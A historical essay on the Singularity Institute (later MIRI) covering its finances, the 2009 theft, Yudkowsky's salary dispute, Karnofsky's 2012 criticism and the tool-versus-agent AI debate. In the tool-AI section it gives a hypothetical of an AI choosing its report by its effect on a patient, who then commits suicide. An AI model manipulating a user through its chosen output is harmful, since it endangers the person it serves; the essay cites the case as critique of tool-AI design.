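MIRI links to the Institute's tax returns for every year from 2000 on. ProPublica has extracted the main figures for 2010 and later, but has only the documents for earlier years. The earlier figures in this table come from *SIAI*, the analysis by a new donor, and from *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a LessWrong post that compares the Institute with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A dash marks a missing figure. Net assets are what the Institute owned minus what it owed. The last column is net assets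 divided by the year's average monthly spending, or the number of months the Institute could have kept operating without new money.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Months in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | – | – | – | – |
| 2004 | – | – | $32,450 | – |
| 2005 | – | – | $95,105 | – |
| 2006 | – | – | – | – |
| 2007 | At least $323,000 | – | – | – |
| 2008 | About $426,000 | More than revenue | – | – |
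| 2009 | About $628,000 | – | About $169,600 | – |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $439,831 | 8 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $430,443 | 5 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 | 7 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 | 30 |

The 2007 figure counts only the three largest gifts. The 2009 balance is the 2010 balance minus the 2010 surplus of $270,229. It could be off by a few thousand dollars, because the later balances don't exactly equal the previous year's balance plus the year's surplus. The 2013 balance, for example, is $5,609 higher than that sum.

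The 2005 return gave a closing balance of $165,284, but the 2006 return opened with $95,105. *SIAI* traced the $70,179 gap to program costs that the Institute had apparently failed to subtract in full. No money had gone missing, but the Institute had overstated its savings by 74%, so it was not watching its accounts closely. The theft of 2009 suggests that it still wasn't by then. MIRI publishes outside accountants' reports only for 2012 onwards, so the earlier figures rest mostly on the Institute's own bookkeeping.

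Revenue grew fourfold between 2008 and 2013, but the growth was less steady than it looks from the totals. Gifts fell from $756,002 in 2010 to $664,211 in 2011, and total revenue rose that year only because the Institute earned more from the Summit and its other programs. In 2012 and 2013, about a fifth of revenue came from selling assets.

### The founders' money runs out

Brian and Sabine Atkins funded the Institute's start, and their largest commitment was to Yudkowsky. His research fellowship paid $24,000 a year, and he lived rent-free on property the couple owned. In November 2002 Brian Atkins announced that a long series of personal financial problems had forced them to stop their funding. They stayed on the Board and still thought the Institute was worth supporting.

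Yudkowsky replied the same day with an appeal for a new backer. He estimated that replacing the stipend and the housing would cost about $32,000 a year. An earlier donor had paid for another four months, and after that he would live on his savings. If those ran low, he would look for a job that left him some energy for the Institute's work, but he would consider this a failure because he thought nobody could realistically do the work part-time.

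He didn't expect help from the big foundations. Most had interests too narrow for a project like his, took many months to decide, and worked through committees whose members were afraid of looking foolish to one another. A small foundation controlled by one or two people seemed a better prospect, and a rich individual the best. He was proved right three years later, when the Institute found such a person in Thiel.

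The Institute had also made the job harder by adopting a rule that the law did not require. Because Yudkowsky was both a director and a paid fellow, it would pay him only from gifts that the donor had specifically released for the fellowship. The rule stopped a director from living off the general fund, but it also meant that ordinary donations could not be used to pay the Institute's main researcher. At the end of 2004 the Institute had $32,450, almost exactly what he had thought one year of the fellowship would cost.

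### Emerson, the move west and Thiel

Tyler Emerson, the new executive director, specialized in fundraising and management. In April 2004 Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, became advocacy director. The Institute's May 2004 newsletter lists a "Challenge Grant Challenge" among its contents, so the Institute was already trying matching drives, in which a large donor promises to match other people's gifts dollar for dollar, up to a limit. It would use this method for most of the next decade.

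The Institute moved from Atlanta to the Bay Area in February 2005. Ten months later, Thiel agreed to match gifts up to $100,000. Timelines reports that the drive ran from December 20, 2005, to February 19, 2006, and reached the limit. With Thiel's match, it raised about $200,000, roughly twice the Institute's assets at the end of 2005.

One commenter under *SIAI Fundraising* suspected that the Institute would never have won Thiel's support if it had stayed in Atlanta, and compared it to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, which moved from Florida to San Francisco and within a year or two was receiving grants of millions of dollars. The timing fits, and rich donors like to meet the people they fund. Emerson gave a different reason in an email that appears in *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!. He wrote that Thiel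 had become involved partly because the Institute's vision, and especially Yudkowsky's work, had impressed him. Thiel could have read that work wherever the Institute was based, but the move probably mattered too, since Yudkowsky had been publishing for years from Georgia without attracting a donor of this kind.

In May 2007 the Institute announced a drive four times as large. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported a $400,000 matching challenge, backed by Thiel, to fund long-term research on safe self-improving AI. According to Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), the Institute wanted the money to expand its research, education and outreach that year and had just added Ray Kurzweil to its board.

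Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* says Thiel funded half of the match, which would be $200,000. This is a weak source, and the returns show a smaller sum. *SIAI* lists 2007 gifts of $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert F. Zahra Jr. and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Thiel may have paid the rest later, or the drive may have raised less than its limit.

The expansion was partly in job titles rather than paid staff. At about this time the Institute listed a team of nine on its website, including directors of outreach, partnerships, strategy and "venture development", but it paid salaries to three people in 2008 and 2009. It spent more than it received in 2008, apparently using up money left over from the year before.

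### The theft of 2009

Emerson left in early 2009, and in February Michael Vassar introduced himself as president. That November Amy Willey Labenz discovered the theft. The Institute reported a loss of $118,803 on its tax return and attributed it to a contractor. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that two former employees had taken the money. A police report from December 2009 lists a loss of only $51,000, so the Institute probably found the rest later.

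The theft took about 41% of the Institute's savings, leaving it with about $169,600 at the end of 2009 instead of about $288,400. The remaining money would have covered about three months of spending at the 2010 rate.

Commenters under *SIAI* disagreed about what the theft implied. One thought it embarrassing that an organization trying to prevent human extinction had not protected itself from such an ordinary risk. Another worried that people who could lose money this way might also lose dangerous AI code, since stealing code isn't much harder than stealing from a bank account. A third replied that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff did their AI work separately from the Summit and the fellows program, and that people more often accused Yudkowsky of too much secrecy than too little. This reply fairly answers the worry about code, but donors were also trusting the Institute's general competence,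 and the theft was real evidence against that.

The Institute responded by making Willey Labenz its chief compliance officer, partly because of what she had found. According to a comment under *SIAI Fundraising*, only one contractor had held the relevant access to the accounts. By 2011 only the president and the chief operating officer had it. Board members could check the accounts online at any time, and they reviewed the transactions at monthly meetings. The board had changed almost completely since 2007. It now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors, so the people with the most money at stake had a majority.

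The Institute pressed criminal charges, and a commenter under *SIAI* explained that it wanted a reputation that would deter others from stealing from it. It told supporters that it could say little during the case, which frustrated some of them. In 2012 it won stipulated judgments, court orders whose terms both sides accept, that required both people to repay everything they had taken. By July of that year, nearly three years after the theft, it had recovered "several thousand dollars", according to Muehlhauser's reply to Karnofsky, which Timelines quotes, but most of the money was still missing.

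### How much depended on Thiel

The Institute raised a lot of money in the fourteen months after the theft, mostly through matching drives. Discover's *Ends today. Last Chance to Contribute to 2010 Singularity Research Challenge!* (2010) reported that a drive to match up to $100,000 was $11,840 short of its goal on the last day.

Later that year Thiel invited wealthy people to an event on "Breakthrough Philanthropy" and offered to match their gifts to eight unusual organizations, including the Institute, up to $1,000 per guest for each organization. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* estimated that 200 people came, so he could have given each organization at most about $200,000 in matching funds. The real sum was probably far lower, since it is unlikely that every guest gave the full amount to every organization.

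Two other donors, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile app startup, offered matching funds for the next drive. *Timelines* dates it from December 21, 2010, to January 20, 2011. According to *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, they would together match up to $125,000. The Institute told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to its ideas, and had become a supporter when he found none. The Institute had an interest in telling this story, but Tallinn did go on to give a great deal. MIRI names him, Evans and the Thiel Foundation among the donors who have each given at least $500,000.

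Small gifts also helped the Institute meet a legal requirement. An American public charity normally has to receive at least a third of its support from the general public, and most of a very large gift does not count towards that third. The Institute therefore needed many small donations to accept large ones, and supporters cited this as a reason to give even a little.

Rough figures the Institute gave Karnofsky in February 2011 put Thiel's $250,000 at between 36% and 50% of its income for the past year. The tax return for 2010 covers nearly the same period but gives higher totals, which lower his share to about 33% of all gifts and 27% of all revenue.

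The accounts also allow a rough estimate of how the Institute would have fared without Thiel's donations. In 2010 it would have received about $665,000 and spent $645,000, just breaking even. In 2011 it spent slightly more than it received. If Thiel gave about the same amount that year, losing his support would have left a gap of about $259,000, more than half of the Institute's savings. It could have survived one year without him but probably not two, unless it cut back.

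Thiel's share was smaller over a longer period. Live Forever Club puts the Thiel Foundation's total gifts to the Institute and MIRI at over $1,627,000. The two had combined revenue of about $9.06 million from 2008 to 2015, and Timelines says the foundation's support ended in 2015. If the gift total is right and includes all his gifts, he supplied at most about 18% of that revenue. The total may leave out what he gave personally before the foundation took over.

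Thiel's early gifts mattered more than this percentage implies, because the Institute had so few other sources of money in 2006. By 2011 its donors included Tallinn, Evans and readers of LessWrong. *SIAI* reports surprise at how much the Institute relied on a few large donors, since its author had expected a broad base of small ones.

### The disputed interview

Some of the Institute's supporters objected to treating Karnofsky's 2011 notes as its position. One who helped with its fundraising called it a lie to describe the notes as an interview with the Institute. This supporter believed Karnofsky had picked Jasen Murray himself, because both came from New York, and that Murray did not understand the Institute's plans or finances.

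Karnofsky answered that he had written to Vassar, who had put him in touch with Murray. Willey Labenz and Vassar had then both sent corrections, which he included before publishing. The supporter thanked him and admitted not knowing any of this.

The figures are fairly accurate too. Murray's estimate of $500,000 in yearly spending probably left out the Summit, which he had just said slightly more than paid for itself. The 2010 return shows spending of $644,669. Subtracting the $158,891 that the Institute earned from its programs, nearly all of it from the Summit, leaves about $486,000. His income estimate was less accurate, since gifts alone came to more than $700,000, the top of his range. The notes are good evidence of roughly what the Institute spent and whom it paid, but not of exact sums.

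### The argument over Yudkowsky's salary

The notes list four full-time employees in early 2011. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, Willey Labenz around $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. Together they earned about $226,000, a little more than the $201,200 the Institute reported as executive pay for 2010, when it reported no other wages.

Yudkowsky's pay caused the most argument. The Institute paid him through research grants until 2005 and by salary from 2006, when officers' pay rose sharply. His salary went up 20% in 2008. The 2009 tax return showed $95,550, which looked like another 7.8% raise. Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company, Paychex, had paid his January 2010 salary on the last day of 2009, so the 2009 return included it.

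His account fits the figures, because an extra month's pay on an unchanged salary adds one-twelfth, or 8.3%, to the year's total, which is very close to the rise that readers had noticed. Thirteen equal payments totaling $95,550 imply an annual salary of about $88,200. That is somewhat more than the $84,000 he remembered and the figure the Institute gave Karnofsky, but both of those were rough.

Before this explanation, the reader who mistook the cost of the Sequences for extra pay had estimated Yudkowsky's total pay for 2009 at about $180,000. One past donor called this figure the worst thing they had learned about the Institute. When the mistake came out, Yudkowsky awarded a point to everyone who had been surprised by the false figure and took one away from anyone who claimed not to have been. Another commenter, who had always assumed the Institute paid high salaries and had therefore never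 donated, gave $10 as a penalty.

The argument continued despite the correct figure. Someone asked how Yudkowsky spent the money, and he replied that it went on healthy food and a large air-conditioned home in an expensive area for himself and his girlfriend, and that he was not saving for retirement. He answered a further question with "My salary is my own, to do with as I wish."

Yudkowsky told people that each extra dollar might help decide whether humanity survived, and asked them to give up part of their income. His sharpest critic argued that, by the same reasoning, he should accept a lower salary and the Institute should move somewhere cheaper. Defenders pointed out that he could have earned much more as a programmer, and that donors and recruits were in the Bay Area.

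The defence of the location is persuasive because Thiel's money followed the move so quickly. The comparison with programmers is weaker, because the Institute wasn't paying Yudkowsky to program. Another commenter proposed paying him for half his time and letting him earn the rest of his income in an ordinary job, to find out what his skills were worth. Others rightly objected that a programmer's wage would not show how good his theory was. Donors therefore had no outside measure of his work, and they could judge only part of it themselves because he kept some of his ideas private.

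The criticism was exaggerated as a complaint about luxury, since few people would call $88,000 extravagant for the Bay Area. But the financial sacrifice was unequal, as Salamon earned less than half as much.

### From Vassar to Muehlhauser

In early 2011 Vassar was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognized experts who would sort out the research on confusing subjects such as diet. He hoped to show that making sense of the world is a skill. The Institute told Karnofsky that the group might end up outside the organization.

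Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern that April. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), he recalled that one of his first projects was to spend more than a hundred hours working with everyone in the organization on its first strategic plan. The Institute was then nearly eleven years old. He later said that as an intern he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate, because "I could see it from the inside and it wasn't pretty" (quoted in Timelines).

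The Institute hired Luke Muehlhauser as a researcher and made him executive director in November 2011. Within hours he invited LessWrong readers to send him questions about the organization, and he answered many of them on video. Vassar left in 2012 to found MetaMed, a company that sold personalized reviews of medical research. Tallinn joined him in the venture, and Thiel put in $500,000, twice what he had given the Institute in the year to February 2011.

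Timelines credits Muehlhauser with making the Institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors. The accounts are consistent with this, as gifts rose by 51% in 2012, his first full year in charge, and by another 32% in 2013. But the increase doesn't prove that he was responsible, because Tallinn and other donors had begun giving before he took charge and the Harry Potter story was bringing in new ones.

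### The budget then and now

MIRI spent $6,508,701 in 2024, more than twice what the Institute spent in 2010, 2011 and 2012 together. Prices rose by about 40% from 2011 to 2024, which explains only a small part of the difference. Yudkowsky's pay rose from about $80,000 in 2011 to $599,970 in 2024.

Yet MIRI's *Form 990* (2025) lists contributions of $595,907 for 2024, less than the $756,002 the Institute raised in 2010. MIRI now funds itself mostly from savings, which come largely from the $25.8 million in gifts it received in 2021. One of the main donors was an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. At the end of 2024 MIRI had $15.2 million left, enough for a little over two years at that year's rate of spending.

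In 2011 the Institute told Karnofsky that a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once it had the right theory and team. MIRI now spends that much a year, but not on building an AI.

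## GiveWell's criticism and the Institute's reply, 2011 to 2012

Some prospective donors to the Institute asked GiveWell about it. GiveWell studies charities in detail and recommends a few of them. At the time it concentrated on international aid, so the Institute was outside its scope. Its co-director, Holden Karnofsky, looked into the Institute anyway and wrote probably the most thorough criticism the Institute received under its old name.

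### From the interview to the public criticism

In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky told the Institute that he accepted many of its most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could wipe out humanity and that building a friendly one first would be enormously valuable. He was unsure whether its team could help, and he wanted to know whether to tell its existing donors to "hold" (keep giving) or "sell" (stop). The Institute had no patents, no commercial products and few publications. He suggested that people with rare insight into AI ought to be able to sell something harmless along the way, such as translation software. The Institute disagreed, for the same reason it kept some of its ideas private.

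The Institute also pointed Karnofsky to Jaan Tallinn as an impressive supporter. The two spoke by phone in May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, and then exchanged emails for six weeks. In the published record (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn put the chance of everyone dying in an AGI disaster at a double-digit percentage and compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one so unfamiliar that trying to defuse it would set it off. Karnofsky compared the work to trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use.

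*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* followed on May 11, 2012, after GiveWell had started GiveWell Labs, a project that could consider any cause. Karnofsky posted it only on LessWrong, where the Institute recruited, and readers voted it up to 329 points. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, said the complaints were either correct, especially about the Institute's past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered by the Institute. Karnofsky offered to read an official reply of up to 50,000 words, and Muehlhauser sent him one of 13,940.

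### A Friendly AI that goes wrong

Karnofsky put the chance of disaster at over 90% if the Institute built an AGI and switched it on, even after proving that its goals were Friendly and having a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the proof.

His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes, and this one could be fully tested only once. He quoted LessWrong contributor Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where, even after decades of practice, researchers often prove a scheme secure and later discover that the proof or their definition of "secure" was wrong. Karnofsky added that the programmers' values might themselves be disastrous in a way nobody foresaw, or that the AI's picture of the world might contain a flaw that showed only after the AI had changed the world a great deal.

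Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. If four separate things all have to go right, the chance of success is about 9% when each has a 55% chance and about 81% when each has a 95% chance. The conclusion depends on the reliability of the steps, which nobody had measured.

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) agreed that most goals that look good at first sight and can be proven stable would still lead an AI to kill everyone. The proof was only meant to stop the goals from drifting while the AI rewrote itself. But he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that the best researchers would miss something. He argued that the human mind is complicated but not infinitely so, so the number of traps is limited. If humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses, he would be "pretty relaxed" about the result.

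He was right that the 90% was not derived from anything. But he conceded a lot with his condition about wrong guesses, because Karnofsky's complaint was that a wrong guess would be fatal.

Muehlhauser's longer reply, published in July, added more ways to fail, including the possibility that the idea of a Friendly AI is incoherent. He thought the objection counted against the Institute only if there was a safer way to build AGI, since otherwise even a modest reduction in the risk was worth having. Karnofsky did not accept this, and Muehlhauser later wrote that they seemed to be talking past each other.

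Karnofsky made a second estimate of over 90% for the chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He argued that the Institute's scenario needed many things to happen together, including a sudden jump to AGI. Specialized AIs, he wrote, might change the world first, or produce better theories of safety than the Institute's.

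Muehlhauser replied that the case did not depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks because they are easy to copy and modify, that they will not necessarily do things people like, and that people can improve the odds by starting work early. He also argued that a fast transition could happen without self-improvement. If the hardware arrives long before the right software, the first human-level program could be copied billions of times almost at once.

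This second estimate has held up poorly. The leading AI companies now employ researchers to work on whether an AI's goals match people's, the same question the Institute studied under a different name. Karnofsky's estimate holds up better if it applies only to the Institute's own theory, since engineers have used little of that theory to build current AI systems.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's most original objection was that the Institute had ignored a safer kind of AI. He described two programs that start with the same step:

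1. Both calculate which action would do most to maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data.
2. The **tool** then displays the calculation in a form the user can understand, with the likely consequences of the action and some alternatives. The **agent** carries out the action.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again. Nothing in the program is trying to get the user to drive anywhere, so it has no reason to trick anyone. He thought that nearly all software worked like this or could easily be made to, and that an AGI that did so would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. People could ask it for help in designing a safe agent, or even use it to improve its own code, as long as the process stopped after a set number of rounds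 and produced another tool.

He complained that the Institute had published almost nothing on this and had assumed that an AGI would be an agent with a utility function. He thought the Institute was therefore promoting a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development.

He had already sketched the tool in a few lines of code for Tallinn. The program goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores it and reports the best. Yudkowsky attacked nearly every part of this. No program can go through all possible actions. With 20 steps and ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer checking a billion a second would need over 3,000 years to go through them. A real program has to take shortcuts, so its answer depends partly on which plans those shortcuts find. Finding good plans in hard subjects may also require the program to do original research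 and write new code, which makes it much less like a map.

The display is also a problem. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a tree of billions of positions. An AGI might recommend a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer when no human could check whether it would work. The programmer might then tell the AI to choose reports that people will understand and that will prove accurate. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of what could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The AI only displayed a report, but it chose the report by its effect on the patient.

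This is a good objection to a tool that selects its words by predicting how people will react, but not to one that prints its results by a fixed rule, which is what Karnofsky had in mind. He said so in his answer and illustrated the proposal with AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent. Programmers with a practical approximation of AIXI could have it compute its best policy, print the policy in readable form and answer questions about the effects. They would adjust the program until its policies looked safe, carry those out by other means, and hand over more control only after a long run of good results.

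Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not do even the first step. It can maximize only some function of its own sensory inputs, and nobody knew how to give it goals about anything outside them. Its predictions come from an enormous mixture of programs, each of which may represent the world in a way people can't understand. Describing a plan's effects is also hard, because listing them all would take forever and the AI must know which ones matter to people. If someone asks for a plan to get a grandmother out of a burning house, the AI may not mention that she would lose her music collection unless it knows she would mind.

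Karnofsky answered that programmers had overcome such problems many times. Google Maps has limited inputs and does not think as he does, yet its display lets him understand and check its advice. Yudkowsky thought the comparison proved little about something as complex as a brain. He gave the example of the algorithm that won a million-dollar prize for predicting which films Netflix customers would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and finding out why it made a given prediction would be much harder than with Google Maps. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways of finding out, and asked for examples of existing software that needed a proof of safety before anyone ran it. One reader offered cryptographic software and the space shuttle's navigation code. Another pointed out that proofs in cryptography often fail because real computers don't meet their assumptions.

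Both men were partly right about later AI systems. Developers rely on testing today's language models, as Karnofsky expected, but they cannot read a model's reasons from a display the way they can read a route from a map.

Yudkowsky had the better case on whether the Institute had been negligent. He listed people who had thought hard about advanced AI without proposing tools as the answer, among them Good, Vinge, Hassabis and the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. He also denied that most software only makes suggestions. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds.

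Finally, Yudkowsky argued that a tool would need the same kind of experts as an agent, so the Institute's work would be useful either way. Muehlhauser agreed that building a self-improving agent was just one approach under consideration. This was a change from how the Institute had usually presented itself, and it made the objection less damaging. But Karnofsky had asked for a clear public argument that AGI must be an agent, and the Institute now said it did not depend on such an argument.

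### Whether to bet on the organization

The other half of the criticism concerned the Institute itself. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he did not take them as evidence that their author was unusually rational. He wrote that good essays on what makes a great basketball player do not show that the writer can play. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognize, such as successful businesses or major awards. Without them, he suspected that the Institute was dismissing its critics as less rational when it should have been re-examining its arguments.

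He had other complaints as well:

- **Endorsements.** Thiel and Kurzweil supported the Institute, but judging by their talks at the Summits, neither seemed to share its views on Friendly AI.
- **Activities.** The staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong and rationality training than on AI.
- **Controls.** The 2009 theft came to more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Muehlhauser conceded most of this. He admitted that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He thought its people were more rational than most but had often overestimated themselves, and that its leaders had been "pretty irrational" about running an organization. He defended the emphasis on building a movement, arguing that a serious research team would need a lot of money and exceptional mathematicians, and that the Institute had to find both first. He cited the Sequences,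 the Harry Potter story and the Summit as evidence that it could.

Karnofsky had tried all three and found them enjoyable but insufficient. He also saw a drawback in the Institute's new description of itself. Donors can check the progress of an organization that has one narrow technical aim. If its mission is to reduce AI risk in whatever way seems best, they have much less to check, so the team must be more impressive to earn their confidence. This was a strong answer to Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky's defense of the Institute against the technical objections.

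### A tiny chance of a huge benefit

Supporters often told Karnofsky that even if the Institute was probably wrong, the stakes were so high that a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He called this argument Pascal's Mugging. Yudkowsky had coined the name, which comes from a story in which a stranger demands money and threatens some unimaginably large harm. If the threatened harm is large enough, paying looks like the better choice however unlikely the threat is, so anyone who makes extreme enough claims can exploit people who reason this way.

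Karnofsky had argued in earlier posts that a very rough estimate should hardly change what people already believe about how much good charities do. A simple version treats both the prior belief and the new estimate as bell curves and gives more weight to the narrower one:

best guess = (m₁/s₁² + m₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Here m₁ is how much good a typical charity does per dollar, s₁ is how widely charities vary, m₂ is the new estimate, and s₂ is its margin of error. If m₁ and s₁ are both 1, and someone estimates that a charity is 1,000 times as good as a typical one with a margin of error of 1,000, the best guess is about 1.001, so the estimate has almost no effect.

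The weak point is the assumption of a bell curve, under which it is practically impossible for any charity to be hundreds of times better than average. Someone who thinks a few charities are that good will get a much higher estimate from the same evidence.

The Institute told Karnofsky in 2011 that it, too, rejected Pascal's Mugging, the argument its supporters were using. Muehlhauser repeated in 2012 that the chance of a large impact was not tiny. The dispute was then about the size of that chance, which was also the weak point of Salamon's argument to Blume.

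Karnofsky also advised donors who cared about human extinction to withhold their money from the Institute. They could put it in a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which they can recommend grants later, and wait for a better organization. He thought this might even help the Institute's mission by giving it a reason to improve. Muehlhauser objected that the charity holding the fund could overrule the donor, but after looking into it he agreed that this was unlikely. He also replied that cutting off the Institute's funding would stop improvements already under way.

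### The repairs

Muehlhauser had already prepared a list of these improvements and posted it under Karnofsky's criticism. The list compared the Institute before September 2011, when he joined the paid staff, with the Institute in May 2012.

| | Before September 2011 | May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | No strategic plan | A plan with input from all staff and the Board's approval |
| Donor records | No database, or a badly broken one | A comprehensive database |
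| Bookkeeping | Accountant's advice ignored | Work with the accountant on best practice, and a search for a bookkeeper |
| Bank accounts | Little monitoring | Fewer accounts, with three or four people checking them |
| Project costs | Almost no detailed tracking | Spreadsheets for major projects, open to the Board |
| Public reporting | Very little | Monthly progress reports and three question-and-answer sessions |
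| Staff | Little direct management | Work logs and regular meetings with the director |

He said this showed an organization "finally reaching a 'basic' level", not a great one. He also credited Amy Willey Labenz with earlier reforms, including monthly financial reports from December 2010.

Yudkowsky suggested that the changes could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that most of them had cost little and many were in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. When he became director and telephoned the Institute's advisors, most of them told him that nobody from the Institute had ever asked for their advice. He concluded that the main obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality", which was almost exactly Karnofsky's charge. Yudkowsky then explained that he had meant something else. He said he had known that he could not run the organization and had relied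 on others who did not manage it either, and the funding had kept it alive until it could afford to take a chance on Muehlhauser.

The list is the Institute's own account of its progress. Later records support at least the part about bookkeeping, since outside accountants' reports on the Institute begin with 2012.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

The discussion continued after the Institute became MIRI. In a transcript from Open Philanthropy (2013), Karnofsky was still asking who did what at MIRI. In a January 2014 conversation about existential risk (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), he said he cared about global catastrophes in general and saw no sharp line between those and human extinction.

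Karnofsky's view of AI later changed a great deal. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) lists the risks of advanced AI as one of the three. He had guessed that the experts who ignored the danger had good reasons they had not bothered to explain, and the distinction between tools and agents had seemed a likely one. As he got to know AI researchers and saw how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he concluded that most of them had no such reasons.

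On the same day, September 6, 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell Labs. It was the largest grant MIRI had received, and about equal to the annual spending the Institute had reported to Karnofsky in 2011.

Open Philanthropy made the grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. It had arranged a review of five papers that MIRI considered among its best, all on "agent foundations", the theory of how an ideal reasoner should decide and reason about itself. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the technical advisors thought this approach had limited potential to reduce the risk. They agreed that it would probably not help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy gave the money anyway,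 partly because MIRI had explained the problem early and its research might improve.

So the funder accepted the Institute's warning but still doubted its theory. Later events supported the doubt, as AI did advance through deep learning. Open Philanthropy (2017) nevertheless raised its support to $3,750,000 over three years, then added $2,652,500 over two more (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019). The three grants totaled $6.9 million.

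### Whether tools stay tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern traces the idea of "tool AI" to Karnofsky's 2011 discussion with Tallinn and argues that tools tend to turn into agents. An agent does not have to wait for a person to approve each step, so it beats a tool wherever speed matters. It can also choose what to look up or try next, which makes it better at finding answers.

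In 2011, Tallinn had warned that a tool would be unstable because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that kept asking it what to do and then did it. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive the car, and that connecting the two was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person."

Companies have since built cars that plan the route and drive it. Language models were also close to Karnofsky's tool at first, because they displayed an answer and left the user to act on it. Programmers then put them inside a loop, equivalent to Tallinn's master program, that prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and prompts it again. As of 2026, such agents write and run software for hours with little supervision, and some also browse the web, send email and buy things for their users.

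The developers did, however, come to build agents roughly as Karnofsky had recommended, by testing models as tools and gradually allowing them to do more. He underestimated how strongly people would want to turn those tools into agents.

He had also considered that someone might rush to build an agent to gain power. He argued that such a person would not stop to use a theory of Friendliness, so the sensible response was to prevent the launch. MIRI has since moved towards this view, proposing an international agreement against building superintelligence too early. Karnofsky has gone to work for Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Karnofsky thinks humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but still gives roughly even odds that things will go well. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to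 make AI safer*, he argues that if everyone worried about the risk left the field, progress would slow only slightly.

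## CFAR, the sale of the Summit and the new name, 2012 to 2013

When Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011, the Institute was doing research, teaching rationality and running the Singularity Summit. By the end of January 2013, a separate charity was teaching rationality, and the Institute had sold the Summit along with its own name.

Both changes were under way before Karnofsky published his criticism in May 2012, so it did not set them off. The Institute had planned a separate training organization in its strategic plan of August 2011, and the Summit's buyer first approached the Institute late that year.

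### From "Rationality Group" to CFAR

The new charity's founding articles date from July 18, 2011, during the boot camp, and call it the Feynman Foundation, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Staff called the project "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org", and an advertisement from March 2012 uses the initials CMR. The Institute announced the final name, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012). The foundation legally took that name on July 10.

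Timelines dates CFAR's tax exemption to July 26, 2011, eight days after its articles of incorporation. This is probably the date from which the exemption applied rather than the date it was granted, since the tax authority can backdate exemptions. The Institute had waited more than eight months for its own exemption, and its July 2012 newsletter (MIRI, 2012) describes CFAR's as recent.

The boot camp had been free, but participants paid for the new workshops. *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (Salamon, 2012) advertised two three-day workshops for $650 each and an eight-day one for $1,500, including a bed and meals. Yudkowsky, Salamon and Muehlhauser taught alongside Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Michael Smith.

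One exercise that people had liked the year before was about the value of information, meaning what it is worth to find something out before deciding. Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 20% chance that an untried route would save five minutes a day, and trying it once would waste ten minutes. Over 200 working days the expected saving is

0.2 × 5 × 200 = 200 minutes

So the commuter should try the route, even though it is probably no better. People tend to get this wrong because they forget how often the benefit would recur.

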